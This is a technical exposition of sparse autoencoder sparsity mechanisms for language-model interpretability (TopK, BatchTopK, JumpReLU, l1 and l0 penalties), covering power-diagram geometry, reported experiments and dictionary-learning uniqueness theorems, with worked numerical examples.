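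Without a separate bias, TopK activates the same latents for an input very close to b as for one far away in the same direction. A JumpReLU with positive thresholds and no bias turns every latent off when x is close enough to b. Turning them off helps if small deviations from b are mostly noise, but hurts if they are faint versions of real concepts. Gao and colleagues rescale each activation vector to length 1 before encoding it, so its original length doesn't affect the code.

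### The regions where each support is selected

Under ReLU or JumpReLU, whether a latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation, so its receptive field is a half-space. Under TopK it also depends on the other latents. The encoder selects the set S of k latents on the region where

w_iᵀx + b_{e,i} > w_jᵀx + b_{e,j} for every i in S and every j outside it.

This region is the intersection of k(m − k) half-spaces. Each boundary is perpendicular to the difference between two encoder directions, w_i − w_j. If there is no separate encoder bias, all boundaries pass through b, and the region is an unbounded pyramid with its tip at b, which Hindupur and colleagues call a hyperpyramid. The receptive field of a latent is the union of the hyperpyramids for all supports that contain it. The inner ReLU restricts this union to the part where the latent's own pre-activation is positive.

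Suppose the encoder directions are the three atoms in the plane from the uniqueness example, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and both biases are zero. A plain ReLU activates the second latent on a 180-degree half-plane. TopK with k = 1 activates it only where the input overlaps more with (0.6, 0.8) than with either of the other directions, which is a 45-degree wedge containing (0.6, 0.8).

For larger k, a receptive field need not be convex. Take k = 2 and the encoder directions (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). On the inputs (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), one of the other two pre-activations is negative, so the first latent is active with a value of 0.1. Halfway between them, at (0.1, 0), the pre-activations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the first latent is off even though the input points exactly along its direction. If all encoder directions have length 1 and there is no bias, a latent is always active on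 inputs along its own direction, because its pre-activation is then the largest.

Hindupur and colleagues infer from these shapes what each activation function assumes about the data. For a latent to respond to only one concept, its receptive field has to match the region where that concept occurs. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a hyperplane can separate from the rest, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK's fixed k also assumes that all concepts have the same dimension, and they test this assumption on data whose concepts vary in dimension.

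### Power diagrams

Budd and colleagues describe the TopK regions exactly, including for encoders with biases, as the cells of a kth-order power diagram. A Voronoi diagram divides space according to which of several given points, called centroids, is nearest. A power diagram first subtracts a weight α_i from the squared distance to centroid i, so a larger weight enlarges that centroid's cell. In a kth-order power diagram, each cell belongs to a set of k centroids and contains the points for which those k have the smallest weighted distances.

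Their theorem says that the TopK regions form a kth-order power diagram with centroids w_i and weights α_i = 2b_{e,i} + ‖w_i‖². To see why, expand the weighted distance:

‖x − w_i‖² − α_i = ‖x‖² − 2(w_iᵀx + b_{e,i}) = ‖x‖² − 2u_i.

The term ‖x‖² is the same for all latents, so the k smallest weighted distances belong to the k largest pre-activations. Conversely, for every kth-order power diagram, there are encoder weights and biases that produce it.

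In the example with three unit directions and no biases, all weights equal 1, so the encoder selects the k directions nearest to the input. For the input (2, 0.5), the squared distances are 1.25, 2.05 and 4.25, and the pre-activations are 2, 1.6 and 0.5. With k = 2, the first two latents are active. Giving the third latent a bias of 1.2 raises its weight from 1 to 3.4 and its pre-activation from 0.5 to 1.7, so it replaces the second latent.

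Without biases, the second-order diagram has three cells. When both input coordinates are positive, the encoder selects latents 1 and 2 below the diagonal and latents 2 and 3 above it. The cell for latents 1 and 3 contains only inputs with two negative coordinates, where all pre-activations are negative and the inner ReLU sets the code to zero. Latents 1 and 3 can never be the active pair because any input that overlaps with both also overlaps with the atom between them.

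The code jumps when an input crosses from one cell to another. At (1, 1), the pre-activations are 1, 1.4 and 1. Just below the diagonal, the code is close to (1, 1.4, 0), and just above it, the code is close to (0, 1.4, 1). With W = D, the reconstruction jumps from about (1.84, 1.12) to about (0.84, 2.12). In general, when one latent replaces another, the code jumps by √2 times the value at which they tie. A JumpReLU latent always jumps by its threshold θ, but the size of a TopK code's jump varies and can be large when many pre-activations are large.

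A kth-order power diagram is also an ordinary power diagram with one centroid for each set of k latents, at the average of those latents' encoder directions. Budd and colleagues add that not every power diagram with the right number of cells arises this way. Their counterexample for k = 2 and four latents places the six centroids at the corners of a regular hexagon. This counterexample fails because those corners are exactly the pairwise averages of the points (1, √3), (1, −√3), (0, 0) and (−2, 0).

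Their conclusion is still correct, because TopK with four latents and k = 2 cannot divide the plane into six parallel strips. Crossing all the strips would change the top pair five times. Along a straight line, two pre-activations can swap order only once, so four latents allow at most six swaps. At least one other swap must occur between consecutive changes of the top pair, or the second change would undo the first. Five changes would therefore require at least nine swaps.

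Within one cell the support is constant, so the SAE is an affine map of rank at most k. Budd and colleagues compare the SAE with the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region, which fits a separate principal component analysis (PCA) in each one. For six regions of rank 2, local PCA needs 12 directions, while a TopK SAE shares four atoms among them. Sharing atoms reduces accuracy, but it means each latent corresponds to the same direction in every region. In a test on 100 points in three clusters in the plane, the SAE reconstructed the data more accurately than k-means clustering, which replaces each point with its cluster's average, but less accurately than k-means with local PCA.

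### Earlier uses of the projection

Makhzani and Frey introduced TopK to autoencoders in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Some earlier methods penalized hidden units whose average activity over the training set differed from a low target. This made each unit rarely active but, unlike a limit of k active units, did not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Their activation was otherwise linear, without a ReLU, so it had the flaw described above when fewer than k entries were positive. They also mentioned finding the k largest entries using ReLUs with adaptively adjusted thresholds, which is another form of the per-input equivalence. They interpreted the encoder as the first step of an iterative thresholding algorithm, so the one-step interpretation of TopK dates from the same paper.

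Bolte and colleagues used the same projection in an algorithm for sparse nonnegative matrix factorization. The algorithm updates the two factors in turn, each time taking a gradient step on the reconstruction error, setting negative entries to zero and keeping a fixed number of the largest entries. Unlike in an SAE, both factors are nonnegative. The limit on nonzero entries applies to each factor as a whole, so one input's code can have more nonzero entries than another's, as in BatchTopK. Applying the limit to each column of the code matrix instead would give TopK.

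The algorithm takes steps short enough for the current dictionary and repeats them until it converges. If the iterates remain bounded and neither factor shrinks to zero, they converge to a critical point of the factorization problem, which may not be the best factorization. This guarantee doesn't apply to an SAE, which takes a single step with learned weights.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced TopK to language models in 2024. They wanted to set the number of active latents directly, without searching for a suitable ℓ1 weight, and to avoid shrinkage. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error and an auxiliary term to counter dead latents, which have stopped activating. The main reconstruction error gives no gradient to latents outside the top k, so a latent that always ranks too low cannot recover from this error alone. The auxiliary term trains the highest-ranked dead latents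 to reconstruct the remaining error.

They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so training begins with W = D, as in the first proximal gradient step. With neither measure, up to 90% of the latents were dead in their tests. With both, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

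## BatchTopK: one sparsity budget for a whole batch

TopK allows k active latents on every input, whether simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch, the group of inputs processed in one training step. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the nk largest pre-activations across the batch and sets the others to zero. One input can then have more than k active latents if another has fewer.

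This operation is again a projection. Let U be the m × n matrix whose columns are the pre-activation vectors. The projection of U is the nonnegative matrix Z with at most nk nonzero entries that minimizes ½‖Z − U‖², where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Neither the objective nor the constraints depend on which column an entry belongs to, so we can stack the columns into a single vector of length nm. This gives the TopK problem with nk in place of k, so the solution keeps the nk largest entries and sets any negative ones among them to zero.

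Take k = 2 and a batch of two inputs with pre-activations

(3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

The budget is four active latents. The four largest values are 3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so the codes are (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0, 0). The first input gets three latents and the second gets one, whereas TopK would give each of them two. Compared with TopK, BatchTopK drops 0.3, which adds 0.045 to the objective, and keeps 0.4, which lowers it by 0.08. The total falls from 0.425 to 0.39.

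As with TopK, definitions differ on negative values. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies ReLU before the selection, which gives exactly the projection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines BatchTopK as keeping the nk largest entries whatever their sign, so a batch with fewer than nk positive entries would have negative values in its codes. This is even less likely than for TopK, because the inputs would have to average fewer than k positive pre-activations.

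### One threshold for the whole batch

In the example, BatchTopK keeps values of 0.4 or more and drops values of 0.3 or less. A JumpReLU with any threshold θ between 0.3 and 0.4 returns the same two codes. Since λ = θ²/2, BatchTopK solves the ℓ0 problem for both inputs with the same weight λ, between 0.045 and 0.08.

With k = 2, TopK requires a λ between 0.08 and 0.72 for the first input and between 0.02 and 0.045 for the second, so no single λ works for both. The per-input limit therefore penalizes an active latent more heavily on the first input than on the second, and BatchTopK removes this difference.

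The budget can also be divided by latent. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats sparsity as a budget of matches between tokens and latents. The Mutual Choice SAE in that paper, developed at the same time as BatchTopK, makes nearly the same selection. The Feature Choice SAE instead allows each latent to be active on a fixed number of tokens in the batch. With four latents and a budget of four, each latent in the example may be active on one input:

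| Rule | Code of the first input | Code of the second input | Objective value | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) | 0.425 | one per input |
| Feature Choice | (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.79 | one per latent |
| BatchTopK | (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.39 | one for the batch |

BatchTopK has the lowest objective value because only its limit allows the four active latents to be anywhere. Feature Choice ensures that every latent is used, an advantage the table doesn't show.

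Ayonrinde points out that selecting the largest values assumes that larger activations matter more, even across latents with different natural scales. A JumpReLU SAE avoids this comparison by learning a threshold for each latent. Using a single threshold is more restrictive only if the atoms have a fixed length, because otherwise rescaling the latents has the same effect as giving them separate thresholds. For example, if two latents need thresholds of 0.5 and 1, doubling the first latent's encoder weights and bias and halving its atom lets both use a threshold of 1, without changing the first latent's contribution to the reconstruction.

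Because the threshold is common to the batch, the selection also depends on the size of each input. Doubling the second input's pre-activations to (1.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) would give each input two latents, while TopK would keep the same latents. Only scaling the whole batch by one positive constant leaves BatchTopK's selection unchanged. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, the July 2024 post that first described the method, normalizes the inputs before encoding them, which removes most of this effect.

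### A fixed threshold after training

During training, an input's code depends on the rest of its batch. If (3, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8) were paired with (5, 4, 3, 2) instead, the four largest values would be 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the first input would keep only one latent. BatchTopK is therefore not a well-defined function of one input, and no penalty on a single code can produce it.

For someone who wants to interpret a code, this is awkward. The July post adds that training batches mix tokens from many texts, whereas the tokens in a batch used later may all come from one text and resemble each other. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection after training with a JumpReLU whose threshold is

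θ = E[smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in a batch],

estimated as an average over a number of batches. All latents share this threshold, and the code of an input no longer depends on its companions.

In the two small batches above, the smallest values kept are 0.4 and 3, so θ would be 1.7. With this threshold, the four codes have 1, 0, 1 and 4 active latents, an average of 1.5 instead of 2. A fixed threshold therefore does not guarantee the budget, even on the batches used to set it. The discrepancy should be small for realistic batches. For k = 32, 4,096 inputs and 12,288 latents, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million values, and the cutoff is an estimate of the level that 0.26% of all pre-activations exceed. If the inputs are random draws, this estimate becomes more precise as the batch grows. BatchTopK is the same as TopK for n = 1 and approaches a JumpReLU with one fixed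 threshold as n increases.

Reported thresholds vary little when an SAE is retrained. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains SAEs with k = 32 on a standard model and an adversarially trained one, three times each. The thresholds are 0.783, 0.785 and 0.787 for the standard model and 0.741, 0.742 and 0.743 for the adversarially trained one. These correspond to ℓ0 weights of about 0.31 and 0.27 in the problem that the activation function solves.

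The July post found that the fixed threshold even improved performance slightly. It attributes this to the cutoff of a single batch being a noisy version of the same threshold, which seems right. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a different conversion to get reproducible counts of how often latents are active together. It uses 5 million tokens to set a separate threshold for each latent, so that the latent is active about as often as under BatchTopK. This preserves each latent's frequency more closely, but it gives a weighted ℓ0 penalty instead of a common one.

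### The comparison with TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on residual stream activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small and 16,384 for Gemma. They set k to 16, 32 or 64 and trained on a billion tokens of web text in batches of 4,096. They measured the normalized squared error of the reconstructions and the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

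BatchTopK generally did better than TopK on both measures. This held for GPT-2 Small at k = 32 across most dictionary sizes, and for both models across the three values of k. BatchTopK also did better than JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every level, but increased the prediction loss less only at k = 16. The paper plots these scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the rankings are easier to cite than the size of the differences.

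With BatchTopK, one sets the average number of active latents directly. A JumpReLU SAE's average depends on λ, and one has to find the right λ by trial, which makes JumpReLU and TopK SAEs hard to compare at equal sparsity. To match k = 64, 32 and 16, the researchers used λ = 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.004 on GPT-2 Small and 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 on Gemma. The same fourfold reduction in active latents took a fivefold increase in λ on GPT-2 Small and a twentyfold increase on Gemma.

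The comparison with TopK isolates the effect of sharing the budget fairly well, since both methods use the same loss, including the auxiliary term against dead latents. The JumpReLU SAEs had no auxiliary term and learned one threshold per latent by gradient descent, so several differences could explain their results. After training, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both use a JumpReLU activation, so any gap between them comes from the thresholds and from what the encoder and decoder learned.

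In the July post, using BatchTopK in an SAE trained with TopK, or the reverse, gave poor results, so BatchTopK's advantage can't come only from selecting larger values once the dictionary is trained. The post also warned that its results came from a single sweep and might be a fluke. The later paper added the second model and the comparison with JumpReLU, but did not test whether people can interpret the latents. In Ayonrinde's experiments at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a shared budget also did better than TopK, though those SAEs had an extra loss term for rarely used latents.

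The researchers attribute the improvement to letting the number of active latents vary between inputs. In the trained SAEs, some inputs had a single active latent and others more than 80. The distribution has a peak at the low end, which comes from the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This token's activation vector is always the same, so one latent can be enough to reconstruct it.

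This token is a clear example but can explain little of the gain. It appears once in each 128-token training sequence. Using one latent for it instead of 32 frees 31 latents for the other 127 tokens, or about 0.24 each, less than 1% of their budget. Most of the benefit must come from differences among those other tokens.

### What sharing the budget changes in the factorization

In the factorization X ≈ DZ, TopK limits each column of Z to k nonzero entries. BatchTopK replaces the column limits with a single limit on the total number of nonzero entries in Z, which fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary between inputs. Every code matrix that satisfies the column limits also satisfies the shared limit, so with the best possible codes, sharing the budget cannot increase the error.

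The average can also be fractional. *Sparse but Wrong* trains toy SAEs with an average of 1.8 active latents per input, which means keeping 900 values in each batch of 500. The researcher still has to choose the average, and *Sparse but Wrong* finds that a wrong value leads latents to mix features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to decompose the atoms of one SAE with a smaller SAE. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on 49,152 atoms, with 2,304 latents and an average of four active per atom. An atom for Albert Einstein has six components, including scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E, while one for the Android operating system has three. A fixed limit of four per atom would have excluded two of the Einstein components.

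*Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (Nadisic, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) studies the same shared budget for a fixed dictionary. Its data include hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. There, the atoms are the spectra of materials, and most pixels contain only a few materials. With optimal codes for the Urban image, a limit of two materials per pixel gave a relative error of 8.27%, and a shared budget averaging two per pixel gave 7.71%.

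Part of that difference arises because some pixels needed fewer than two materials, so the per-pixel limit left some of the budget unused. Another image, Jasper, gives a fairer comparison because the two methods used almost the same number of nonzero entries. The limit of two led to an average of 1.78 materials per pixel and an error of 6.18%, while a shared budget averaging 1.8 per pixel reduced the error to 5.74%. The gain in these data therefore comes mainly from placing the entries better. It may not carry over to an SAE, whose encoder ranks latents by their pre-activations rather than by how much each would reduce the reconstruction error.

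A shared budget also brings the limit on active latents closer to the ℓ0 penalty when atoms overlap. In the earlier example with the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and the input x − b = (1.2, 0), no λ gives the code with one active latent. Now take two copies of this input and a budget of two. Giving each copy one latent leaves a total error of 0.92. Giving one copy both latents and the other none leaves 0.72, and this is also a solution of the ℓ0 problem with λ = 0.36. (An encoder could not find it, since identical inputs have identical pre-activations.)

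Nadisic and colleagues use a similar algorithm. It first finds the best code of every size for each column, then repeatedly adds nonzero entries to the column whose error falls most per added entry, until the budget is used up. The error reduction per entry at which it stops acts as a common λ. They prove that the total squared error exceeds the best possible total by at most the largest squared error of a single column. With thousands of columns, this gap is usually negligible, so a shared budget and a common ℓ0 weight select codes of nearly the same quality.

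For language, letting the number of active latents vary by input may matter most over long texts. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of language model activations, a rough measure of how many concepts they contain, rises steadily with position in the text. They argue that SAEs, including BatchTopK, assume the number of active concepts follows the same distribution at every position. TopK is plainly a poor fit for this data, since its limit is the same at every position. BatchTopK can activate more latents on later tokens if the pre-activations there are larger. But it still assumes a uniform λ, so to be active, a latent has to reduce the activation function's objective by the same minimum amount on the first token as on the five-hundredth.

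## Which factorization each penalty selects

Suppose a solver, rather than a one-step encoder, finds the best nonnegative code for each input. The penalties can then select different codes for the same dictionary and different dictionaries for the same data.

### Two exact codes for one input

Take b = 0, the input x = (0, 0, 1) and five atoms of length 1. Two wide atoms are 60° from x on opposite sides:

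p_1 = (0.866, 0, 0.5), p_2 = (−0.866, 0, 0.5).

Three near atoms are 20° from x and evenly spaced around it:

q_1 = (0.296, 0.171, 0.940), q_2 = (−0.296, 0.171, 0.940), q_3 = (0, −0.342, 0.940).

The wide atoms add up to x, so a coefficient of 1 on each reconstructs it exactly. The near atoms add up to (0, 0, 2.819), so a coefficient of 1/2.819, or 0.355, on each of the three also reconstructs x exactly. The wide pair has fewer active latents, but its coefficients sum to 2, compared with 1.064 for the three near atoms.

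For λ = 0.05, the lowest objective values with each set of atoms are:

| Active atoms | ℓ1 objective | ℓ0 objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One near atom | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| Wide pair | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Near three | 0.052 | 0.150 |

The ℓ1 penalty selects the three near atoms. Shrinkage lowers their coefficients from 0.355 to 0.336 and leaves an error of length 0.053 along x. The inner product of this error with each near atom is exactly λ, as optimality requires. Its inner product with each wide atom is only 0.027, which is less than λ, so adding a wide atom would raise the objective. Because the ℓ1 problem is convex, no other code can do better. The same conditions hold for every λ below 0.94, so no ℓ1 weight selects the wide pair.

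The ℓ0 penalty selects the wide pair. Any other two atoms give an objective of at least 0.111, and three active latents incur a penalty of 0.15 even with no reconstruction error. A single near atom has the next-lowest objective, and it is selected instead once λ exceeds 0.058. No ℓ0 weight selects the near three, because the wide pair reconstructs x equally well with one fewer latent.

With a limit of k = 2, the wide pair is the only exact code. A limit of k = 3 allows four exact codes: the wide pair, the near three, and two mixtures, each combining one wide atom with two near ones. All four have the same objective value, so the limit doesn't determine which one a solver returns.

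The smallest possible sum of coefficients for x is 1/t, where t is the height at which the ray from the origin through x leaves the convex hull of the atoms and the origin. The ray crosses the segment between the two wide atoms at height 0.5 and leaves the hull through the triangle of near atoms at height 0.940. The smallest sum is therefore 1/0.940 = 1.064, and the ℓ1 code uses the three near atoms. If the wide atoms were more than 1.88 times as long as the near ones, the ray would leave the hull through the segment instead, and ℓ1 would select the wide pair.

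The code that the ℓ0 penalty selects depends on the dimension of the cone that contains x. Two latents are enough for an exact code only if x lies in the cone spanned by two atoms, and a small displacement can take it out of that cone. If x moves to (0, 0.1, 1), the pair's objective rises to 0.105, and a single near atom (q_1 or q_2) now has a lower objective of 0.097. The exact ℓ1 code changes gradually, from 0.355 for each near atom to 0.452, 0.452 and 0.160.

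### Narrow and wide cones

Now let the dictionary vary, still with atoms of length 1. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so every exact code satisfies

‖x‖ = ‖Σ z_i d_i‖ ≤ Σ z_i = ‖z‖₁.

Equality holds only if x points along an atom. The ℓ1 penalty therefore favours dictionaries whose atoms lie close to the data.

Suppose the data fill the quadrant between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has two atoms. If the angle between the atoms is ω, an input at angle ψ from the middle of their cone has an ℓ1 cost of

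‖x‖ cos ψ / cos(ω/2).

With atoms along the axes, the penalty is 2 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0). Moving the atoms outwards to −10° and 100° raises the penalty by 23% for every input in the quadrant, to 2.47 and 1.23 for these two. If the reconstruction has to be exact, the best cone is the narrowest one that still contains the data, which puts the atoms on the axes.

The ℓ0 penalty differs between the two dictionaries only for inputs on an axis. Such an input needs one latent with the original atoms but two with the opened ones. For example, the exact code of (1, 0) with the opened atoms is (1.05, 0.18). Inputs strictly inside the quadrant need two latents with either dictionary. With TopK and k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct all data in the quadrant exactly, so they are equally good.

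The ℓ1 penalty can identify the axes even if no input is sparse, as long as some inputs come arbitrarily close to them. With as many independent atoms as dimensions, the nonnegative ℓ1 penalty doesn't measure sparsity. Exactly one vector h then satisfies hᵀd_i = 1 for every atom d_i, so the coefficients of x sum to hᵀx, and this sum averages to hᵀx̄ over the data, where x̄ is the mean input. With atoms along the axes, the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average penalty as two copies of (0.5, 0.5), although the first pair has one active latent per input and the second has two. Sparse inputs affect which atoms the ℓ1 penalty selects here only because they lie on the boundary of the cone and so prevent it from narrowing.

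This argument requires nonnegative codes. Signed codes can also reconstruct inputs outside the atoms' cone. For unit-length inputs spread evenly over the quadrant, the lowest average ℓ1 norm of exact signed codes is 1.13, with atoms at about 13° and 77°, compared with 1.27 for atoms on the axes. Nonnegativity rules out the narrower pair because reconstructing (1, 0) from it requires a negative coefficient.

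Allowing errors also moves the atoms inwards. For the same evenly spread inputs, nonnegative codes and λ = 0.05, the best atoms under the ℓ1 penalty are at about 12° and 78°. A slightly narrower cone lowers the penalty a little on nearly every input and leaves small errors on the few inputs outside it.

Under the ℓ0 penalty, the atoms move even further, to about 18° and 72°. Dropping the weaker latent of an input at angle θ from an atom lowers the penalty by λ and adds an error of ½ sin²θ, which reduces the total loss for θ up to 18.4°. Moving an atom 18.4° inward from an axis puts such inputs on both sides of it instead of one. With k = 2, narrowing the cone does not reduce the loss, so the best dictionaries are still the axes and every wider pair. For this data set, only the limit of k = 2 keeps the original atoms among its solutions, though not uniquely.

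The ℓ1 penalty favors a spare atom near many inputs more consistently than the ℓ0 penalty does. Suppose a dictionary with an atom along each of two axes gains a third along the diagonal. The input (1, 1) then needs one latent instead of two, and the ℓ1 norm of its code falls from 2 to 1.41. Both penalties therefore favor the new atom, even if the axes are separate concepts that merely occur together. An exact code for (1, 0.9) still needs two latents, but its ℓ1 norm falls from 1.9 to 1.37, so only the ℓ1 penalty favors the atom for this input. With a limit of k = 2, the new atom gives no advantage for either input, because two latents were already enough.

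An experiment on natural images fits this pattern. In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023) learned dictionaries of unit-length atoms from 137 photographs, using an iterative solver to compute the codes. They compared the ℓ1 penalty with several closer approximations to ℓ0, including CEL0, the continuous penalty with the same global minimum as ℓ0. At equal sparsity, the ℓ1 method needed about 20 atoms per input dimension to reconstruct the images as well as CEL0 did with about 2. Hard thresholding and an ℓ1/2 penalty needed intermediate numbers of atoms, but converged more reliably than CEL0 when the dictionary was large.

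The result is plausible because a penalty that favors atoms close to the inputs should work better with more atoms. But shrinkage also makes ℓ1 reconstructions worse at equal sparsity, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. The experiment also allowed negative codes, so it provides little evidence about nonnegativity.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose each input is a combination of at most k atoms from a dictionary D. The sparsity limit identifies D if no other dictionary of the same size can reconstruct the inputs equally well with at most k active latents. D can be unique only up to reordering and rescaling, because the order of the atoms is arbitrary, and so are their lengths unless a constraint fixes them.

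Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a theorem of this kind in 2006. They required any 2k atoms to be linearly independent, which guarantees that no two codes with at most k active latents have the same reconstruction. They also required at least k + 1 inputs for each possible support of k atoms, with any k of those inputs linearly independent. Finally, they required that no k + 1 inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace other than the span of k atoms. Cohen and Gillis (2018) object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this last condition comes close to assuming uniqueness from the start.

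*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removes it by using more inputs. There are C(m, k) possible supports, and the paper places kC(m, k) inputs on each, again with any k of them linearly independent. In a rival dictionary, the codes for the inputs on one original support also have only C(m, k) possible supports, so at least k of those inputs must share one. Those k inputs span a k-dimensional subspace, which must therefore be the span of k columns in each dictionary.

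This holds for every support, so the two dictionaries generate the same collection of subspaces. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates the individual atoms. For example, with three atoms and k = 2, the inputs lie on three planes, and each pair of planes meets in the line through one atom.

Real data may never contain most of the possible supports. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) requires only some of them, provided that each atom occurs in the same number of supports and is the only atom common to all the supports that contain it. If two atoms always occurred together, the data would determine the plane they span but not their directions within it. For 25 atoms and k = 5, one suitable collection of supports is the rows and columns of a 5 × 5 grid of atoms, since each atom is the only one in both its row and its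 column.

The theorem also covers noise and a dictionary with too many atoms. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. In the grid example, a dictionary with 27 atoms instead of 25 must still contain good approximations to at least 23 of the original 25. The theorem requires independence only for sets of atoms that combine two of the supports in use, not for every set of 2k atoms.

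A second theorem by Garfinkle and Hillar applies to a slightly different ℓ0 problem, which minimizes the total number of active latents over all inputs, subject to a limit on the error of each reconstruction. The sparse coding problem for SAEs instead minimizes the sum of the error and the penalty, so its solution can have a larger error on one input if that input then uses fewer latents. As in the quadrant example, this trade-off can move the atoms.

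Cohen and Gillis study dictionaries whose m atoms are linearly independent, so m is at most the input dimension. If k is smaller than m, every input lies on at least m − k of the m hyperplanes that are each spanned by all but one of the atoms. Finding the dictionary is then equivalent to finding these hyperplanes.

In three dimensions with k = 2, nine inputs, three on each of three planes, can also lie on a second set of three planes. This counterexample refutes an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. If four inputs lie on one plane and no two are parallel, any set of three planes that fits the inputs must include that plane. Any other plane meets it in a line and contains at most one of the four inputs, so three other planes cannot contain all four. Three inputs on a second plane and two on the third are then enough to determine the remaining planes, again with nine inputs in total.

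For larger dictionaries, it suffices to have

⌊m(m − 2)/(m − k)⌋ + 1

inputs on each hyperplane, any m − 1 of them linearly independent. With five atoms and k = 2, this is six per hyperplane. Ten inputs can be enough for all five hyperplanes, one for each pair of atoms with generic coefficients, because each hyperplane contains six of the ten pairs. The earlier theorems need more:

| Theorem | What it compares | Inputs for m = 5, k = 2 |
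|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | codes with at most k active latents, with conditions on the rival | 30 |
| Hillar and Sommer | codes with at most k active latents | 200 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | codes with at most k active latents | 55 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | total number of active latents | 305 |
| Cohen and Gillis | codes with at most k active latents, independent atoms | 10 |

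If a fixed share of each code is zero, the number of inputs Cohen and Gillis require grows only in proportion to m. *BLISS* (2026) describes a newer uniqueness proof that uses constrained volume minimization and applies to independent atoms.

SAEs usually have many more atoms than dimensions, so these results, which need fewer inputs, do not apply. For 12,288 latents and k = 32, Garfinkle and Hillar's bound for codes with at most k active latents is about 10¹⁰¹ inputs, whereas Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on a billion tokens. The bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that much less data seemed to be enough in computer experiments. Still, the guarantee does not cover any trained SAE. Even checking whether every set of 2k atoms is independent is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large dictionaries.

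### Local results for the ℓ1 penalty

The theorems for the ℓ1 penalty only concern local identifiability. A dictionary is locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of the average ℓ1 norm of exact codes. No small change to the dictionary lowers this average, but a very different dictionary might have a lower one.

In 2010, Gribonval and Schnass analysed this problem for noiseless data with random sparse coefficients and as many independent unit atoms as dimensions. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sharper condition for the same setting, one that is sufficient and almost necessary. If no two atoms have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value, the dictionary remains a local minimum with up to order 1/μ² active latents per input, but in general not with more. Gribonval and Schnass's condition limited the size of the whole dictionary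 to order 1/μ². *Sparse but Wrong* cites Wu and Yu's result as applying to overcomplete dictionaries, but Wu and Yu explicitly exclude them.

The coefficients in these models are Gaussian, so positive and negative values are equally likely. When an atom tilts slightly, some coefficients that were exactly zero become nonzero, and their absolute values increase the penalty whichever way the atom tilts. Changes in the coefficients that were already nonzero partly cancel because their signs vary. If enough coefficients are zero, the first effect is larger, so the original dictionary is a local minimum and the penalty rises roughly linearly as an atom tilts away from it.

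The correct dictionary can be a local minimum even when some inputs are not sparse. In one example, Wu and Yu use two atoms in the plane with an inner product of 0.7, each active with probability 0.2. The dictionary is still a local minimum, although about 11% of the nonzero inputs combine both atoms and lie off the two lines. For a fixed sparsity level, the number of random inputs needed grows only as m log m. The experiments that confirm the predicted boundary used ten atoms and 2,000 inputs. Because they started the search at the correct dictionary, they test whether an algorithm stays there and do not show that it would find the dictionary from a random start.

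### What nonnegativity changes

None of these theorems uses nonnegativity. Hillar and Sommer draw the coefficients in their random constructions from the interval between 0 and 1, but rival codes may have negative entries. Cohen and Gillis leave theorems designed for nonnegative coefficients to future work.

The theorems for k-sparse codes still apply to nonnegative data that meet their conditions. If no signed code with a different dictionary fits the data, then no nonnegative code does either. Nonnegativity also removes the sign ambiguity, because flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients would make the coefficients negative. The ℓ1 results are harder to extend because they assume that coefficients are distributed symmetrically around zero.

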